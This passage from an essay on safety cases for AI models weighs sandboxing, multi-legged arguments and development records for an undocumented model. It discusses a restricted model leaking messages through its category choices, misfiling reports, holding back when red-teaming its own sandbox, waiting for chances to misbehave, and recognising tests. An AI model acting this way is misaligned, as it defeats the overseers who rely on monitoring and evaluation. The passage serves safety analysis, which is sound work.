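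A model could still send messages through its choice of category. Each choice among 20 categories carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so 100 reports a day could carry about 430 bits, or 54 characters. Over a year that adds up to a few pages, and an accomplice who knew the code would have to collect the category numbers. The larger danger is that the model misfiles reports of cracked parts. The buyer can reduce this risk by having engineers read every report that mentions certain parts, and a random sample of the others, regardless of the category the model chose.

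The premises are now that the isolation works (say 0.97), that the buyer has thought of every harm a wrong category could cause (0.95), and that nobody loosens the restrictions during the year (0.95). Their product is about 0.88, and knowing the development history would not change it. On these figures, the safety case for the restricted strong model is as well supported as the one for the unrestricted weak model.

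The drawback is that the buyer paid for a model that could run an office and is using it to sort forms. Adding email would let the model try to persuade people, and adding a code editor would let it write programs that run outside the isolated computer. Each added tool brings back some of the need to trust the model, so the buyer could leave a tool out until there is a separate safety argument for it.

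Restrictions also need to be built by people or systems that the model can't influence. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a telecommunications practitioner recommends having one AI build the system and an independent AI build its guardrails, just as software firms have different people develop and test a program. So the model from the auction shouldn't write its own sandbox or screen its own answers. It can help attack the sandbox, as long as the buyer also uses other attackers in case it holds back.

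Bishop and colleagues suggest that organisations introduce software of uncertain pedigree in less critical applications first, which builds a track record in their own setting. They also list not using such software as an option if it is too difficult to justify. For a capable model with no history, the buyer could begin with harmless clerical work and use the results to decide whether to go further. However, a model that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would behave well there too.

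### Combining two lines of argument

A developer can also support one claim with two separate lines of argument, or legs, so that the claim still has support if one leg is unsound. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, and those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are unsound.

Doubts about the two legs are often related. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound, and both rely on the same list of threats, which has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that would ruin both. Both legs are then unsound at least 5% of the time, and chance coincidences among the other doubts raise the total to about 5.3%. The second leg therefore roughly halves the doubt, instead of reducing it to a tenth as it would if the doubts were independent.

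*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works through a more realistic version in which the evidence is also uncertain. Each leg of the argument depends on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the evidence gives 90% confidence in the claim, so one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If both assumptions are false, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false.

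| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, so that they are always false together | 81%, the same as with one leg |

These figures are calculated as if two sound legs were no better than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain and the assumptions were independent, the confidence would be 97.2%, which Bloomfield and Littlewood consider perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

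A formal proof complements a statistical test better. The proof's assumption has a 90% probability of being true, in which case the claim is certain. If the assumption is false, the test still gives the claim a probability of 81%. Together they give 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 98.1%, provided that the assumptions are independent. For the isolated computer, the buyer could combine a certificate that the software passes on only category numbers with a red team that looks for routes the specification overlooked.

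Two legs with different weaknesses are much harder to find for the model's own conduct. Suppose the buyer's behavioural tests and its probes each leave 40% doubt. If the doubts were independent, both legs would be unsound 16% of the time. But someone who trained the model to hide its behaviour might have defeated both methods at once. If the two legs share 30 points of their doubt, both are unsound about 31% of the time, so the probes have helped very little. Pairing the behavioural tests instead with a control leg that has 20% doubt, only 5 points of it shared, would bring the joint doubt down to about 11%.

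Development records are useful here because they have different weaknesses from tests. A company can lose or falsify its records, but its model can't rewrite them in response to a probe unless it had access to them. The safety case for the protection software at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station combined a leg on the design process with one on the built system. The auction buyer can't include a leg on the development process, so all its legs have to come from the finished model or the system around it.

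Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied dependence between the legs of an argument in more detail. In their model, one leg is a proof that the software meets its written specification, and the other is 4,602 tests without a failure. The proof helps only if the specification is right, and the tests help only if the oracle, the program or person that judges each result, can recognise a failure.

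In one example, the assessor thinks the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and that there is a 10% chance both are wrong. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 4%. The remaining doubt about the claim is 12% after the proof alone, 7.4% after the tests alone and 6.2% after both, so the proof adds little to the tests.

In another example, the specification has a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle 50%, but the chance that both are wrong is only 10%, less than independence would imply. The assessor also starts with somewhat more favourable beliefs about the software. Each leg alone leaves 12% doubt. Together they leave 4.5%, still well above the 1.4% that multiplying the two figures would give. Littlewood and Wright recommend scepticism about claims of 99% confidence from two legs that give 90% each.

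As in Salako and Zhao's calculations, a perfect record could lower confidence by making an assessor doubt the oracle. An assessor who began 99.6% sure that a system met its target was only 66.8% sure after 17,921 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this result. But an evaluator who has an AI system judge millions of a chatbot's answers should take the possibility seriously, particularly if the judge and the chatbot may share some training.

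Legs of a safety argument may share mistakes even when different people produce them. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. The physicists were overconfident in their accuracy, even though many separate groups had checked one another's work.

### The objection from aircraft

Feakins and colleagues would reject the buyer's approach because, in their field, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they take the system out of service. They criticise the frontier AI sketches for arguing mainly that a model is safe to release because its developers couldn't find anything wrong with it.

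They compare this with aviation. Aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Manufacturers do test, for example by checking what a bird strike does to a propeller, but testing is one step among many. They argue that in any other safety-critical industry, testing the finished system without considering the earlier decisions would not be enough to claim that it was safe.

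Their alternative also has the developer first remove hazards where possible, then reduce those that remain. A developer worried about weapons knowledge would first consider the pre-training data, then train the model on human preferences, then add further training and guardrails for what still gets through. Someone would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. Their example safety argument has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment, and the auction buyer would have to leave the development branch empty.

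Much of this objection is right for the strong model. Testing can't establish very low failure rates, and a model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently in a test than in real use. A good account of how engineers prevented a failure gives a reason to expect safety in conditions nobody has tested.

The objection is much weaker for a system that couldn't do much harm if it failed. Nobody needs the design records of a 50-gram foam glider to let a child throw it in a park, because its weight limits the damage. Similarly, the safety cases for the weak model and the isolated computer that sorts maintenance reports rely on limits that hold even if the development went badly.

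A defender of evidence about the finished model can also reply that AI developers don't know their product the way aircraft engineers know theirs. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and choose a beam that will carry it. A frontier model's abilities are by-products of training, and Barnett and Thiergart quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing attempts to predict them as "a fun guessing game". A record of development decisions is weaker evidence if the people who made the decisions couldn't predict the results.

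The gap that Habli and colleagues describe between a good process and a safe product exists even in ordinary software. Littlewood and Wright note that assessors rely heavily on expert judgement to get from claims about how a system was built to claims about the system itself. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". If one AI agent writes a reward environment and another reviews it, the company may have a record of every step but no employee who understands what the environment taught the model.

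Developers may also misreport what they did. They have a commercial reason to leave out an embarrassing training run, and even an honest summary can omit an important detail. Barnett and Thiergart hope that evaluators can track what makes models more capable, but this depends on developers understanding those factors and reporting them honestly, and a developer could fail at either.

The buyer's figures show how much this reply is worth. The 0.95 for "the model does not hide its behaviour" applies only if the records are complete and correct. If they aren't, and the reviewer is then no better off than with no records, the figure is 0.6.

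| Chance that the records are complete and correct | Confidence that the model does not hide its behaviour | Confidence in all four premises |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| No usable records | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Doubtful records are worth less than reliable ones but more than none. They could be worse than none if they lead a reviewer to skip tests, so reviewers have reason to run the tests anyway. The reply therefore weakens the safety cases of developers who rely on their records, but it doesn't strengthen the buyer's. If nobody understands how a model came about, the developer is in much the same position as the buyer.

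Feakins and colleagues suggest that evidence about an organisation and its training culture may matter more as models become more capable, because opaque systems need careful organisations around them. Some earlier work implies instead that such evidence matters mainly for models of low capability. Feakins and colleagues' argument seems right about the organisation that runs the model, and the buyer can provide evidence of its own conduct from the day of delivery. It is less convincing about the organisation that built the model if AI agents did most of the building, because even careful staff can't vouch for work they didn't follow.

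The buyer could also retrain the model so that part of its training history is known. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which further training reduced a model's measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A buyer that did the same would know exactly what the new training rewarded. But it would measure the improvement with tests, and a model that recognised the tests could show the same drop without behaving any better in use.

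Feakins and colleagues describe a principle in British safety regulation that operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a comparable model with good records is for sale at a similar price, replacing the one from the auction is a cheap way to reduce the risk. The buyer would then find it hard to justify using the undocumented model for general office work, even if the buyer's own tests found nothing wrong.
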